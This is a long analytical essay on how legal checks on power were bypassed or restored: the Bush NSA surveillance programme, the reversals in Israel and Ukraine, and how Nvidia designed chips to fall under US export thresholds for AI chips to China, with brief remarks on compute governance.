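The court refused almost no applications before 2003, when it turned down four of more than 1,700, according to the Justice Department's annual reports to Congress. This may show deference, or that government lawyers fixed weak applications before a judge ruled on them. Senior intelligence officials thought the court's procedure was too slow and the Act too narrow for what they wanted to do. Unlike the governments of Hungary and Pakistan, Bush was not reacting to a defeat.

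### The programme

Most public knowledge of what followed comes from a review that Congress ordered in 2008. The inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of five agencies interviewed about 200 people and published the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). In 2015, the government released a redacted version of their full classified report, also from 2009. Several people who had designed or approved the programme did not give interviews, so evidence of their reasons comes mainly from memoranda and colleagues.

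Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, NSA director Michael Hayden approved an analysis of which telephone numbers were contacting each other. According to the Offices of Inspectors General, his lawyers added by hand that the analysis could cover only foreign numbers, because American ones needed a court order. The White House then asked, through the Director of Central Intelligence, whether the NSA could do more. Hayden replied that it could not under existing law. When asked what he would do with more authority, he listed what would be useful and technically feasible, and that list became the basis of the surveillance programme.

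Bush signed the first authorisation on 4 October. It let the NSA intercept international calls and emails without a court order when the agency had a reasonable basis to conclude that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. The NSA also collected metadata, which shows which numbers and addresses contacted each other but not the content of the messages. The programme's code name was Stellar Wind.

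The president renewed the authorisation every 30 to 60 days for more than five years, and each renewal was reviewed only by people who worked for him. Intelligence analysts wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat, at first without knowing its purpose. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph about the danger of further attacks. He recalled first receiving this paragraph from a senior White House official. A Justice Department lawyer checked whether the threat still justified the surveillance, and the Attorney General certified the order. Staff came to call the assessments "scary memos", and no intelligence director declined to sign one.

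### The legal theory

John Yoo worked in the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive on what the law permits. On 2 November 2001, four weeks after the programme began, he wrote the first opinion directly defending it.

Yoo accepted that, as written, the 1978 Act was the only statutory route for this kind of surveillance. But he argued that binding the president to that route would unconstitutionally limit his power to defend the nation. He said lawyers should therefore read the Act as leaving that power alone unless Congress had clearly said otherwise, and he thought it had not. On this reading the Act was only a "safe harbor", meaning that surveillance with a court order was certainly lawful, but surveillance without one was also lawful if it was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

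The Act's own text makes this hard to accept. One clause lets the government conduct surveillance without court orders for fifteen days after Congress declares war. Congress had evidently considered wartime and expected the government to return to the court after that. Yoo mentioned neither this clause nor *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the leading case on a president who acts without Congress in wartime. In that case, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills.

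Yoo's successors, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, made a different argument in a 108-page opinion in May 2004. A week after the attacks, Congress had authorised the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible, and they argued that this covered intercepting the enemy's communications. Their argument is better than Yoo's because it relies on permission from Congress rather than a power to override it. But the fifteen-day clause counts against it as well. A formal declaration of war lets the president wiretap without the court's approval for only fifteen days, so it would be odd if a resolution that did not mention wiretaps let him do so indefinitely.

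### Who knew

Bush personally decided which officials outside the operation could learn of the programme. Until May 2003, the only people in the Justice Department outside the FBI who knew about it were Yoo, Attorney General John Ashcroft and James Baker, the department's senior intelligence lawyer. Ashcroft learned of it on the day he first certified it. Yoo's superior, Jay Bybee, was never told about it and learned from the press that Yoo had written the opinions.

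Baker discovered the programme by accident when he noticed strange language with no stated source in an ordinary warrant application, according to TheBlaze's *Classified report reveals how a government lawyer discovered a secret NSA surveillance* (2015). The NSA's own inspector general did not learn of it until August 2002, according to emptywheel's blog post *Stellar Wind and the Intelligence Oversight Board Reports*. *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance* (2009), a declassified volume by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, adds that the NSA could not get access to the legal opinions that supported its work.

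The leaders of the two congressional intelligence committees had their first briefing on the programme on 25 October 2001. Hayden said no member ever suggested stopping it. But they could not discuss it with colleagues, hold a public hearing or propose a bill about it without revealing the secret.

From January 2002 to January 2006, the only member of the surveillance court who knew about the programme was its presiding judge, first Royce Lamberth and then Colleen Kollar-Kotelly. As a result, Justice Department lawyers began to check ordinary applications for information that came from the programme. They called this "scrubbing", and Kollar-Kotelly changed the procedure when she took over. Because so few judges and lawyers knew about the programme, the work fell unevenly on them. But although the government told the presiding judge about the programme, it did not ask for approval, so the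 judge had no application to refuse.

The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on a single lawyer, Yoo, for the first legal assessment. Colleagues in the Office of Legal Counsel normally check every opinion, but none could check his. His opinions contained legal errors and did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing. Ashcroft later wrote that he had been certifying the programme under a misimpression. Secrecy had therefore weakened the executive's own legal review, the only review left once the court had been bypassed.

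### The dispute of March 2004

Philbin took over Yoo's role in 2003 and persuaded the White House to give Goldsmith access to the programme. Both concluded that parts of it had no legal basis. Deputy Attorney General James Comey agreed after a briefing in early 2004, and on 4 March he went through the problems with Ashcroft, who also agreed. Later that day Ashcroft went into hospital with acute pancreatitis, leaving Comey as acting Attorney General.

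The current authorisation was due to expire on 11 March. At a White House meeting two days earlier, Vice President Dick Cheney warned Comey that refusing to certify its renewal would put thousands of lives at risk. Comey still refused. On the evening of 10 March, White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales and Chief of Staff Andrew Card took the document to Ashcroft's hospital bed. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin had got there first. Comey later testified that Ashcroft repeated the legal objections, pointed to Comey and said that Comey was now the Attorney General.

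Bush renewed the programme anyway the next morning, and Gonzales certified it instead. The new authorisation stated that the president's powers as commander in chief overrode any conflicting law, including the 1978 Act. Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller drafted resignation letters, and Mueller told Bush that a presidential order alone could not make the FBI's participation lawful.

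Comey did not tell the FBI to withdraw, because Goldsmith advised him that the president's legal determination bound the whole executive branch. Gonzales later told him the same in writing. But on 17 March, Bush decided to stop or change the activities that the Justice Department could not support. Documents released later indicate that the main one was the bulk collection of internet metadata. The officials had no legal power to overrule the president. They won the concession because he needed their cooperation and could not risk their resignations. The surveillance court had no comparable leverage over him.

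### Approval without control of the equipment

The telephone and internet companies owned the cables and switches that carried the messages. When the court issues an order, the government delivers it to a company, and the company provides access. The order makes the access lawful and can compel a reluctant company, but the equipment works without it. Once the government and a company agreed to proceed, they could intercept messages without any action by a judge, so Bush did not need to replace or pressure the judges.

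Companies still had reason to want official assurance, because helping with unlawful surveillance could expose them to lawsuits. The law did not require the Attorney General to certify Bush's authorisations, but in practice his signature took the place of a judge's order. Gonzales told the inspectors general that the signature mattered partly because "cooperating private sector personnel" needed to know that the Attorney General had approved the programme.

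In 2006 USA Today reported that Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, had refused to hand over its customers' call records without a court order. But Qwest could protect only its own network, and other companies cooperated.

The law required the court's approval, but nothing physically stopped the people who operated the equipment from using it without that approval. Keyholders would be in a stronger position if chips could not run without their cryptographic approval, though this would not help with undeclared AI computing power.

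### The case for the programme and the replies

Defenders of the programme cite the emergency in October 2001, when officials feared that more attackers were already in the country. CIA officials said that applications to the court required extensive paperwork and several high-level approvals, and that the judges did not always decide quickly. The Act also predated mobile phones and the internet. Hayden argued that the programme was less intrusive than it sounded, because the NSA usually listened to a target for a much shorter time than a typical court order allowed.

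The Act already let the Attorney General authorise surveillance at once in an emergency and apply to the court within 24 hours, which Congress extended to 72 hours in December 2001. The programme's defenders answer that he first had to be satisfied that the evidence would meet the court's full standard. Hayden acknowledged in 2006 that the programme's test was "a bit softer" than the court's. The defenders are therefore objecting to how much evidence the law demanded as well as to its speed. Changing the standard was up to Congress, which was already amending the Act in October 2001 as part of the Patriot Act.

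The constitutional argument for bypassing the surveillance court is stronger than Yoo's opinion made it look. In 2002 the special court that hears appeals from the surveillance court wrote that it took for granted the president's inherent power to gather foreign intelligence, and that the 1978 Act could not encroach on that power. But the case concerned a different question, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether a president may disregard the Act.

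Defenders can also cite the NSA's internal checks. Managers reviewed the choice of targets, and the agency's inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse. This is some evidence in the programme's favour, although he began overseeing it ten months after it started.

The emergency argument for bypassing the court was strongest in the first weeks and weakened with each renewal. The Justice Department's inspector general thought the government should have begun moving the programme to the court earlier, because it had become a permanent tool.

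### How useful it was

Hayden told the Offices of Inspectors General that the programme was an early warning system and extremely valuable against al-Qaeda. He had told the Senate in 2006 that it would almost certainly have identified two of the September 2001 hijackers. People who used its results were more reserved. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center called it "one tool in the tool box". Most leads that reached the FBI had no connection to terrorism, and the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the information had value in some investigations but "generally played a limited role" in the FBI's counterterrorism work. The CIA's inspector general could not reach a conclusion because the agency had no system for tracking how useful the reports were.

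Intelligence officials struggled to name specific attacks the programme had stopped, according to NWA Online's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA*, which drew on the declassified version of the report. This does not prove that the programme stopped none, since intelligence seldom comes from one source and parts of the report remain secret.

The secrecy that kept the programme from its critics also accounted for some of its disappointing results. The CIA told many senior managers about the programme but too few of the analysts who could have used it. The NSA often sent the FBI and CIA reports with little context, to hide their source.

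### What exposed it and what ended it

The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. Bush confirmed the next day that the NSA was intercepting some international communications without court orders, but he did not confirm that it was also collecting metadata. Judge James Robertson resigned from the surveillance court within days. In January 2006 the government began to brief judges on the court other than the presiding judge.

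The surveillance continued after publication, and Bush kept renewing the authorisation for another year. In August 2006 a federal judge in Detroit ruled that the programme was unlawful, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2007 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their own communications.

The presidential programme ended in stages, as the government obtained court orders for each part. Kollar-Kotelly approved the collection of internet metadata in July 2004, after questioning the application. The court approved the collection of telephone metadata in 2006. In January 2007 Judge Malcolm Howard granted part of an application covering the content of calls and emails, and the last presidential authorisation expired on 1 February.

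The first of these orders came seventeen months before the Times article, so the dispute inside the Justice Department started the move to the court. The article probably sped up the later orders, because customers began suing AT&T in January 2006, which gave companies a stronger reason to want court orders. The orders also undermine the claim that the court could not have accommodated the programme. The court imposed conditions, and it renewed its approval even though the declassified DOJ Office of the Inspector General volume records later violations of the metadata orders.

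### What the Acts of 2007 and 2008 changed

Once the programme was under the court, the judges could refuse to approve it. In the spring of 2007 another judge, Roger Vinson, read the 1978 Act more narrowly than Howard had and would not let the NSA decide whether there was probable cause against each foreign target. The government asked Congress to change the law. The Protect America Act, which Bush signed on 5 August 2007, allowed the government to conduct surveillance inside the United States without individual court orders if it reasonably believed the targets were abroad. The Act expired in early 2008.

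The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 created a longer-lasting version, mostly in Section 702. It can apply, for example, when an engineer in Lahore emails his cousin in Chicago through an American company.

1. Under the 1978 Act, the NSA would have needed an order against the engineer to collect those emails from a cable in the United States, and a judge would have had to find probable cause to believe that he was a foreign agent.
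2. Under Bush's authorisations, the NSA decided for itself whether there was a reasonable basis to link one of the two to al-Qaeda.
3. Under the 2008 Act, the NSA still chooses him without a judge, and he need have no link to terrorism. He only has to be a foreigner whom the NSA reasonably believes to be abroad and whose messages may contain foreign intelligence.

Once a year, the court now reviews certifications that set out the categories of intelligence the government wants, along with the rules for choosing targets and handling Americans' information. Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026) lists the current categories as counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade. The judges no longer decide whether the engineer is a proper target. The Offices of Inspectors General noted that this change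 gave the government broader authority over international communications than under the part of the programme Bush had acknowledged.

The 2008 Act did not declare the earlier surveillance lawful, but it protected companies that had helped with it. Courts had to dismiss lawsuits against them if the Attorney General certified that they had acted on official assurances. The Act also tightened some rules. The government now needed a court order to target an American abroad, and only a statute that expressly mentioned surveillance could create an exception to the 1978 Act. That last rule excludes the argument that the 2001 resolution on force authorized the surveillance. It would not restrain a president who claimed, as Bush did in March 2004, that his constitutional powers displaced the 1978 Act.

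Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after the House rejected an extension, but collection continued. The court had approved another year of it in March. It had also objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Companies must still comply or risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Before the lapse, some carriers had indicated that they might stop taking part, Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that collection had not fallen substantially, but asked Congress to renew the law soon in case companies began to refuse.

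## Removals of power that were undone in Israel and Ukraine

The Bush administration hid its surveillance programme from most of its potential opponents for four years. Israel's parliament in July 2023 and Ukraine's in July 2025 instead cut the powers of independent bodies publicly. Israel's Supreme Court annulled the Israeli measure after five months, and Ukraine's parliament reversed its own after nine days.

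### Israel's reasonableness test

Israel has no single written constitution. Its parliament, the Knesset, has instead passed a series of Basic Laws, which the courts treat as constitutional. A simple majority can usually pass or amend a Basic Law, so almost any governing coalition can change the constitution. Fidesz and Pakistan's coalition both needed a two-thirds majority to do this. The Knesset has only one chamber, and the coalition that controls it also forms the government, so the courts are the main check on ministers.

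Israeli courts can check a minister by asking whether his decision was reasonable. A judge identifies the considerations the minister had to take into account, looks at how much weight he gave each, and annuls the decision if the balance he struck was extreme. A 1980 ruling, *Dapei Zahav v. Broadcasting Authority*, made unreasonableness a ground for annulment in its own right, even if the minister had acted honestly and within his legal powers.

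The Supreme Court used the test in January 2023 against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who had made Aryeh Deri, the leader of an allied party, minister of health and of the interior. Deri had been imprisoned for bribery two decades earlier, and in 2022 he pleaded guilty to tax offences and received a suspended sentence. The Knesset had just amended a Basic Law so that this sentence would not disqualify him, and Netanyahu could point to Deri's many voters. The judges ruled 10 to 1 that Deri could not stay in office. Most held that Netanyahu had given so little weight to the convictions, and to public trust in government, that the appointment was extremely unreasonable. Some cited the fact that Deri had obtained a lenient plea deal by letting the trial court believe he was leaving politics. Netanyahu dismissed him within days.

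Two weeks before that ruling, Justice Minister Yariv Levin had announced a broad plan to reduce the Court's power. Mass protests stalled most of it, but on 24 July 2023 the coalition passed one part, Amendment No. 3 to Basic Law: The Judiciary. The amendment barred every court from considering whether decisions by the cabinet, the prime minister or other ministers were reasonable, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy explained. The opposition boycotted the final vote, which the coalition won 64 to 0.

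The amendment narrowed the grounds of review without removing any subject from the courts' review. Judges could still annul a minister's decision for bad faith, discrimination or lack of legal authority. In Deri's case, the justices who relied on his plea deal could have reached the same result, but the others could no longer have weighed his criminal record against his political usefulness. Supporters thought judges should never have done this, because the test was so vague that it let judges replace a minister's judgement with their own.

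### The ruling of 1 January 2024

The campaign group Movement for Quality Government, the Israel Bar Association and others filed eight petitions, which the Israeli Supreme Court decided together as *Movement for Quality Government in Israel v. The Knesset*. All fifteen justices heard the case in September 2023, the first time the whole Court had sat together. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, and the country was at war when the judges announced their decision on 1 January 2024.

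Twelve of the fifteen justices held that the Court may review a Basic Law and annul it in extreme cases, according to *Translation of official abstract of Movement for Quality Government v. Knesset* (Sharon, 2024), which sets out each justice's reasoning. In 2021 the Court had said that the Knesset may not use a Basic Law to deny the state's core character as Jewish and democratic. The twelve reasoned that somebody must be able to enforce this limit, and several stressed that a temporary majority can change Israel's constitution without any special procedure. Justice Khaled Kabub gave the example of all 120 members of the Knesset voting to extend their own term without special circumstances and calling the result a Basic Law. He reasoned that they would still have exceeded their authority.

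Eight of those twelve justices voted to annul the amendment, making the final vote 8 to 7. They read it literally as covering every ministerial decision, including a refusal to act and even a plainly capricious choice. Deputy President Uzi Vogelman wrote that it created a system in which "there is law but no judge". The majority worried especially about ministers appointing and dismissing the officials who are supposed to restrain them, and about governments misusing public resources before an election. Justice Isaac Amit added that the duty to be reasonable matters most while officials are preparing a decision, before anyone sues. He expected the duty to gradually lose its force if no court could enforce it.

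The other four justices who accepted the power to review Basic Laws would have let this amendment stand. One of them, Justice Yechiel Kasher, thought that it would weaken judicial review without making it ineffective. The other three proposed to read the amendment narrowly, so that it abolished only the balancing test of 1980 and left courts free to annul arbitrary decisions. Justice Alex Stein pointed out that the bill's explanatory notes described this aim. The narrow reading would have let the Court keep much of its power without annulling the amendment. Justice Ruth Ronen answered that neither the wording nor the purpose of the amendment supported this reading, and that it gave judges no clear instructions for later cases.

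Justice Noam Sohlberg made the most serious objection, that the Court had no authority to review a Basic Law. He noted that the majority disagreed about where this authority came from. Some relied on the 1948 Declaration of Independence, and others on a clause that lets the Court grant relief for the sake of justice. Sohlberg thought that judges who disagreed about the source of a power should not use it to annul a constitutional law, especially by a majority of one. Justice David Mintz agreed, and added that the Court had a conflict of interest because it was ruling on its own powers. Both also thought the case was premature, since no court had yet interpreted the amendment.

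The objection about authority is hard to answer from the text, because no Basic Law expressly allows the Court to annul another. The majority had to rely on the structure of the state, and its argument is strongest where nobody else could stop a governing coalition from rewriting the rules in its own favour. Ronen also suspected the Knesset of a conflict of interest, since the amendment had no opposition support and took effect at once. If the Court had waited for a real dispute, a government could have dismissed an awkward official first and argued about it later, and the KESMA merger showed how hard it is to reverse a decision that has already taken effect. Hungary's Constitutional Court refused in August 2026 to consider the content of a constitutional amendment, but the Hungarian constitution expressly confines that court to reviewing procedure, and no Basic Law placed such a limit on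 Israel's Court.

The result also depended on when the court ruled. President Esther Hayut and Justice Anat Baron had retired in October, and by law they could deliver judgments for only three more months. Both voted to annul the amendment. Without them, the court would have upheld it by 7 to 6.

Lawfare, a legal analysis site, judged that this ruling and another one that January had effectively ended Levin's plan. But after trying to limit what judges may decide, the coalition passed a law in March 2025 changing the committee that selects Israel's judges. The law, which takes effect after the next election, replaces the committee's two members from the Israel Bar Association with lawyers chosen by the coalition and the opposition.

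### Ukraine's law of 22 July 2025

After a revolution in 2014, Ukraine created two bodies to deal with corruption among senior officials. The National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) investigates, and the Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) supervises its investigations and takes the cases to court. The prosecutor general heads the whole prosecution service. The president fills the post with parliament's consent and without an open competition. In July 2025 it had just gone to Ruslan Kravchenko, whom many regarded as loyal to President Volodymyr Zelensky.

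The law that put the two bodies under Kravchenko began as draft law 12414, a bill about investigating wartime disappearances. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that the amendments on NABU and SAPO appeared unexpectedly on 22 July, months after the bill's first reading. A committee recommended a vote the same day, 263 members of the 450-seat parliament voted in favour, and Zelensky signed the law that evening. Committee member Yuliia Yatsyk complained in Ukrinform's *Draft law on NABU considered by parliamentary committee without comparative table* that her colleagues had voted blindly because nobody had given them a table showing what the amendments changed.

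According to a statement from NABU and SAPO before the vote, the law would let the prosecutor general:

- read the file of any NABU case, or give another prosecutor access to it
- give NABU detectives binding written instructions, and transfer the case to another body if they disobeyed
- settle disputes about which body should investigate
- personally sign notices of suspicion, which formally make someone a suspect, against senior officials
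- close an investigation at the request of the defence
- decide whether the head of SAPO could join the prosecutors working on a case

The heads of NABU and SAPO kept their posts, but Kravchenko could now decide which cases their staff investigated and whether those cases went ahead.

A prosecutor general could use some of these powers to harm an investigation without openly refusing to act. Transparency International Ukraine, an anti-corruption group, cited the case of Oleksandr Yurchenko, a member of parliament whom NABU suspected of taking a bribe. SAPO had no head at the time, so NABU needed an earlier prosecutor general, Iryna Venediktova, to sign the notice of suspicion. She took seven days to sign it, which in the group's view blocked the investigation. The group also warned that wider access to files would make leaks more likely, and that suspects who learned of an investigation early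 could destroy evidence. It named Deputy Prime Minister Oleksii Chernyshov among the officials whose cases the prosecutor general could now close.

The government said it had to rid the agencies of Russian influence. Shortly before the vote, authorities had arrested two NABU officials on suspicion of working with Russia. Zelensky also complained that criminal cases worth billions had gone unresolved for years, according to a Bosnian news report, Avaz's *Najveći protesti od početka rata* (roughly "biggest protests since the start of the war").

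Infiltration was a real danger for a country at war, but it was a better reason for background checks than for a power to close cases against ministers. The law that later restored the agencies' independence took most of the new powers away from the prosecutor general. It also required NABU officers to take polygraph tests and gave the Security Service of Ukraine six months to check staff with access to state secrets for links to Russia, as ZMINA's *Ukrainian parliament supported the return of NABU and SAP independence* (2025) reports.

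### Nine days

Thousands of people gathered in Kyiv, Lviv, Dnipro and Odesa on the evening of the vote to demand a veto, but Zelensky signed the law while they were still in the streets. These were the first big anti-government protests since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and they took place under martial law. OSW's *Ukraine* (2025) suggests that people feared the law would block Ukraine's path into the European Union.

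The EU warned that Ukraine might lose payments from a loan scheme backed by interest on frozen Russian assets. Money from the European Investment Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development was also at risk, and the International Monetary Fund warned that it might withhold $4.8 billion. OSW thinks the government had not foreseen the protests or the strength of the foreign response.

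On 24 July, two days after signing the law, Zelensky sent parliament a new bill that his staff had drafted with NABU and SAPO. Parliament passed it on 31 July by 331 votes to none, and he signed it the same day. Given the size of parliament, at least 144 members must have voted for both laws. The prosecutor general can now take a case from NABU only if the war has made the responsible body unable to work, which OSW considers very unlikely.

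The reversal did not cover everyone who had lost protection. The law of 22 July had also made it easier for the prosecutor general to take cases from ordinary prosecutors and to dismiss senior ones by reorganising their departments, and it let him fill top posts without a competition while martial law lasts. Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky restores anti-corruption agencies’ independence* (2025) reported that these changes stayed in force outside SAPO. Serhiy Gorbatuk, a former senior prosecutor, told the newspaper that the law had made an existing problem worse. He said that his colleagues had never been independent in practice, and that prosecutors general had long used reorganisations to punish the disloyal.

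### What the agencies did next

The agencies opened 367 new cases in the second half of 2025 and named 103 suspects, twelve of them top officials, according to NABU's *367 new cases, 103 suspects, 70 convicted*. Courts convicted 70 people in the same period. These figures show the agencies were working, but many of the convictions must have come from investigations that began long before July.

The most important case, NABU's Operation Midas, became public on 10 November 2025. The agencies alleged that a criminal group had made contractors of Energoatom, the state nuclear power company, pay 10 to 15 per cent of the value of their contracts or risk losing their payments or their status as suppliers. An office in central Kyiv had laundered about $100 million. Detectives had collected thousands of hours of recordings and searched more than 70 places.

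The investigation had begun in the summer of 2024, so the law of July 2025 took effect in the middle of it. For nine days Kravchenko had the legal power to demand the recordings. If the law had survived, he would also have controlled the notices of suspicion against ministers. The timing suggests that the law's supporters may have wanted to protect people in the case, but it does not prove that they knew what NABU had recorded.

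The case reached people close to the president. One suspect, Timur Mindich, co-founded the television studio that made Zelensky famous and left Ukraine the night before NABU announced the operation, according to UA.News' *"Midas" Reaches the Finish Line* (2026). Former energy minister Herman Halushchenko later became a suspect. Andriy Yermak, the powerful head of the president's office, resigned in late November 2025 after NABU searched his home. He came under suspicion of laundering money through a luxury housing project near Kyiv, and in May 2026 a court ordered him held unless he posted bail of 140 million hryvnias (about $3 million). He left detention four days later, according to Bereziuk's *NABU and SAPO complete investigation into "Midas" corruption case in energy sector*. Chernyshov, whose case Transparency International Ukraine had worried about, is a suspect in the same housing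 project.

NABU and SAPO completed the main investigation in November 2026 and opened the files to the defence. They now put the bribes at more than $111 million and almost €12 million over five years. UNN's *When films are louder than evidence* criticises the agencies for publicising the case in a series of films while presenting only two episodes, worth $115,000, in court, and for establishing no loss to Energoatom. The criticism of the publicity is fair, because no court has convicted the suspects. The failure to establish a loss matters less, because the alleged victims of the kickbacks were contractors, and an official can take a bribe without costing his employer money. The case shows that the agencies could investigate the president's circle, but their accusations remain unproven until a court tests the recordings.

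#### An investigation of the prosecutor general's office

In September 2026 NABU searched Kravchenko's offices. *How a corruption scandal and loyalty to Zelensky brought down Ukraine’s prosecutor* (Sukhov, 2026) describes an investigation into prosecutors who allegedly protected fraudulent call centres. NABU charged Serhii Kropyva, an official in the prosecutor general's office, with organised crime and with laundering about $2 million. People on NABU's recordings mention a "boss" whose patronymic and earlier job match Kravchenko's. Kravchenko denies involvement, and NABU had not charged him when he resigned on 7 September.

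The law of July 2025 gave the prosecutor general control of every corruption case, including any about his own office. Under it, Kravchenko could have demanded the files of this investigation and removed detectives from it by transferring the case. The reversal kept such cases out of his control.

A week after resigning, Kravchenko said from abroad that he had signed a notice of suspicion against NABU's director, Semen Kryvonos, for forging documents. His own office denied that such a notice existed, according to Zaikova's *The Verkhovna Rada voted for the resignation of Prosecutor General Kravchenko*. Zelensky suspended Kravchenko the same day, and parliament approved his dismissal with 317 votes on 15 September, Interfax-Ukraine's *Verkhovna Rada dismisses Prosecutor General Kravchenko* reports. NABU and SAPO called the accusation part of a systematic attack on them. The accusation targeted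 NABU's director and would not have changed the agency's powers.

Members of parliament have since proposed changes in both directions. A June 2026 bill would extend NABU's jurisdiction to more officials and let SAPO settle disputes about who investigates, according to Sud.ua's *NABU will receive an expanded list of top suspects*. Another bill, which passed its first reading on 11 November, would restore competitions for senior prosecutors, though not for the prosecutor general. Critics in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian parliament passes EU-linked prosecution reform bill slammed by anti-graft experts* object that serving prosecutors would dominate the selection panels. Neither bill would put NABU back under the prosecutor general.

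### Conditions for a reversal

Israel's amendment and Ukraine's law both stated which powers they removed, so opponents understood them on the day they passed. The wording of the McCardle repeal, by contrast, had hidden its effect even from some members of Congress. But publicity alone did not always stop a removal of power or get it quickly undone. Israelis had protested for months before the Knesset passed the amendment, and Hungary's limit on reviewing tax laws was in its constitution for fourteen years.

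The Israeli and Ukrainian measures also left someone able to resist. The Knesset's amendment stopped judges from reviewing whether ministers' decisions were reasonable, but it did not remove the power over Basic Laws that the Supreme Court had claimed in 2021. The judges used that power to annul the amendment, defending their own jurisdiction. Ukraine's agencies had no such power and depended on outside help from protesters and foreign lenders, whom parliament could not control by passing a law.

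That kind of help may not work elsewhere, because few governments depend on foreign money as heavily as Ukraine, which needed it to keep its state running during a war. Lenders also tend to defend only what they monitor. They had made SAPO's independence a condition of support, and Ukraine restored it within days, but ordinary prosecutors were still waiting for their protections in November 2026.

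Speed mattered because it left little time to use the new powers. Israel's judges could annul the amendment without having to undo a series of ministerial decisions that had relied on it. It is unclear whether Kravchenko used his powers during the nine days. If he had closed a case, a later law might have reopened it, but no law could have reversed the leak of a file to a suspect. Keyholders would face the same difficulty, because restoring their powers would not undo a training run a developer had already finished without their approval.

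Two cases cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, since they occurred together. Studying only successful reversals also leaves out measures that met similar resistance and survived. Hungary's Fourth Amendment of 2013 was just as public, yet its limits on the Constitutional Court stayed in force despite the Venice Commission's criticism. The Commission could give advice but could not annul a law or withhold a loan.

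## How limits on AI chip exports were avoided and redrawn, 2022 to 2026

Keyholders could refuse only the uses of compute that the law required them to approve, so much would depend on whether a legal boundary around compute could be avoided or redrawn. The longest test of such a boundary so far is the United States' requirement, in force since October 2022, for a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences. The president can direct BIS, so the chip rules are evidence about legal boundaries but not about bypassing an independent body.

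Chinese companies have kept obtaining American computing power for several reasons, which are often confused. Chip designers legally made chips that fell just under the published limits, and Chinese companies rented chips abroad, which was also mostly legal. Smugglers supplied others illegally. The American government also chose to allow sales it had earlier refused. A better threshold helps against chips designed to fall just under the limits, and policing helps against smuggling, but neither stops a government that wants to allow sales.

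### The rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new control category, 3A090, for the most powerful chips. Exporters needed a licence to send them to China, and BIS would normally refuse it. BIS justified the limit by citing China's use of advanced computing for nuclear weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

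A chip fell into the category only if it reached two thresholds. The first was a processing power of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. BIS later called this measure total processing performance (TPP). The second threshold was for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives it as 600 gigabytes per second. Exchange speed matters because developers split the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which must constantly share results.

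Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, soon began selling the A800 in China, a version of its existing A100 with the same processing power but with links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the newer H100 modified in the same way. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower links had not prevented it from training a large model.

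### The rewrite of October 2023

A year later, BIS stopped using link speed as a test (The National Law Review, 2023). BIS wanted to cover chips that fell below the 2022 limits but "were still useful for training advanced AI" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily). A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip. BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, this was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one.

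The table sets the limits beside Nvidia's published specifications. The densities are rounded.

| Limit or chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Covered in 2022? | Covered in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 limit (both figures needed) | 4,800 | 600 | not used | | |
| 2023 upper tier | 4,800, or 1,600 with high density | not used | 5.92 for the 1,600 test | | |
| 2023 lower tier, test one | 2,400 to under 4,800 | not used | 1.6 to under 5.92 | | |
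| 2023 lower tier, test two | 1,600 or more | not used | 3.2 to under 5.92 | | |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Yes | Yes |

The A800 shows how the two rules differ:

1. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives a TPP of 4,992, which is above 4,800.
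2. Under the 2022 rule its links also had to reach 600 gigabytes per second. They reached only 400, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.
3. Under the 2023 rule the TPP of 4,992 settles the matter, and the exporter needs a licence that BIS would normally refuse.

Nvidia then designed the H20. Its 148 trillion operations per second give a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins. A chip can also fall into that tier if its density reaches 3.2, but the H20's is 2.9. Because BIS no longer counted link speed, Nvidia could restore the links to 900 gigabytes per second. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. The chip was weak for training, but its fast memory made it well suited to running finished models, since a chip doing that spends much of its time reading the model from memory.

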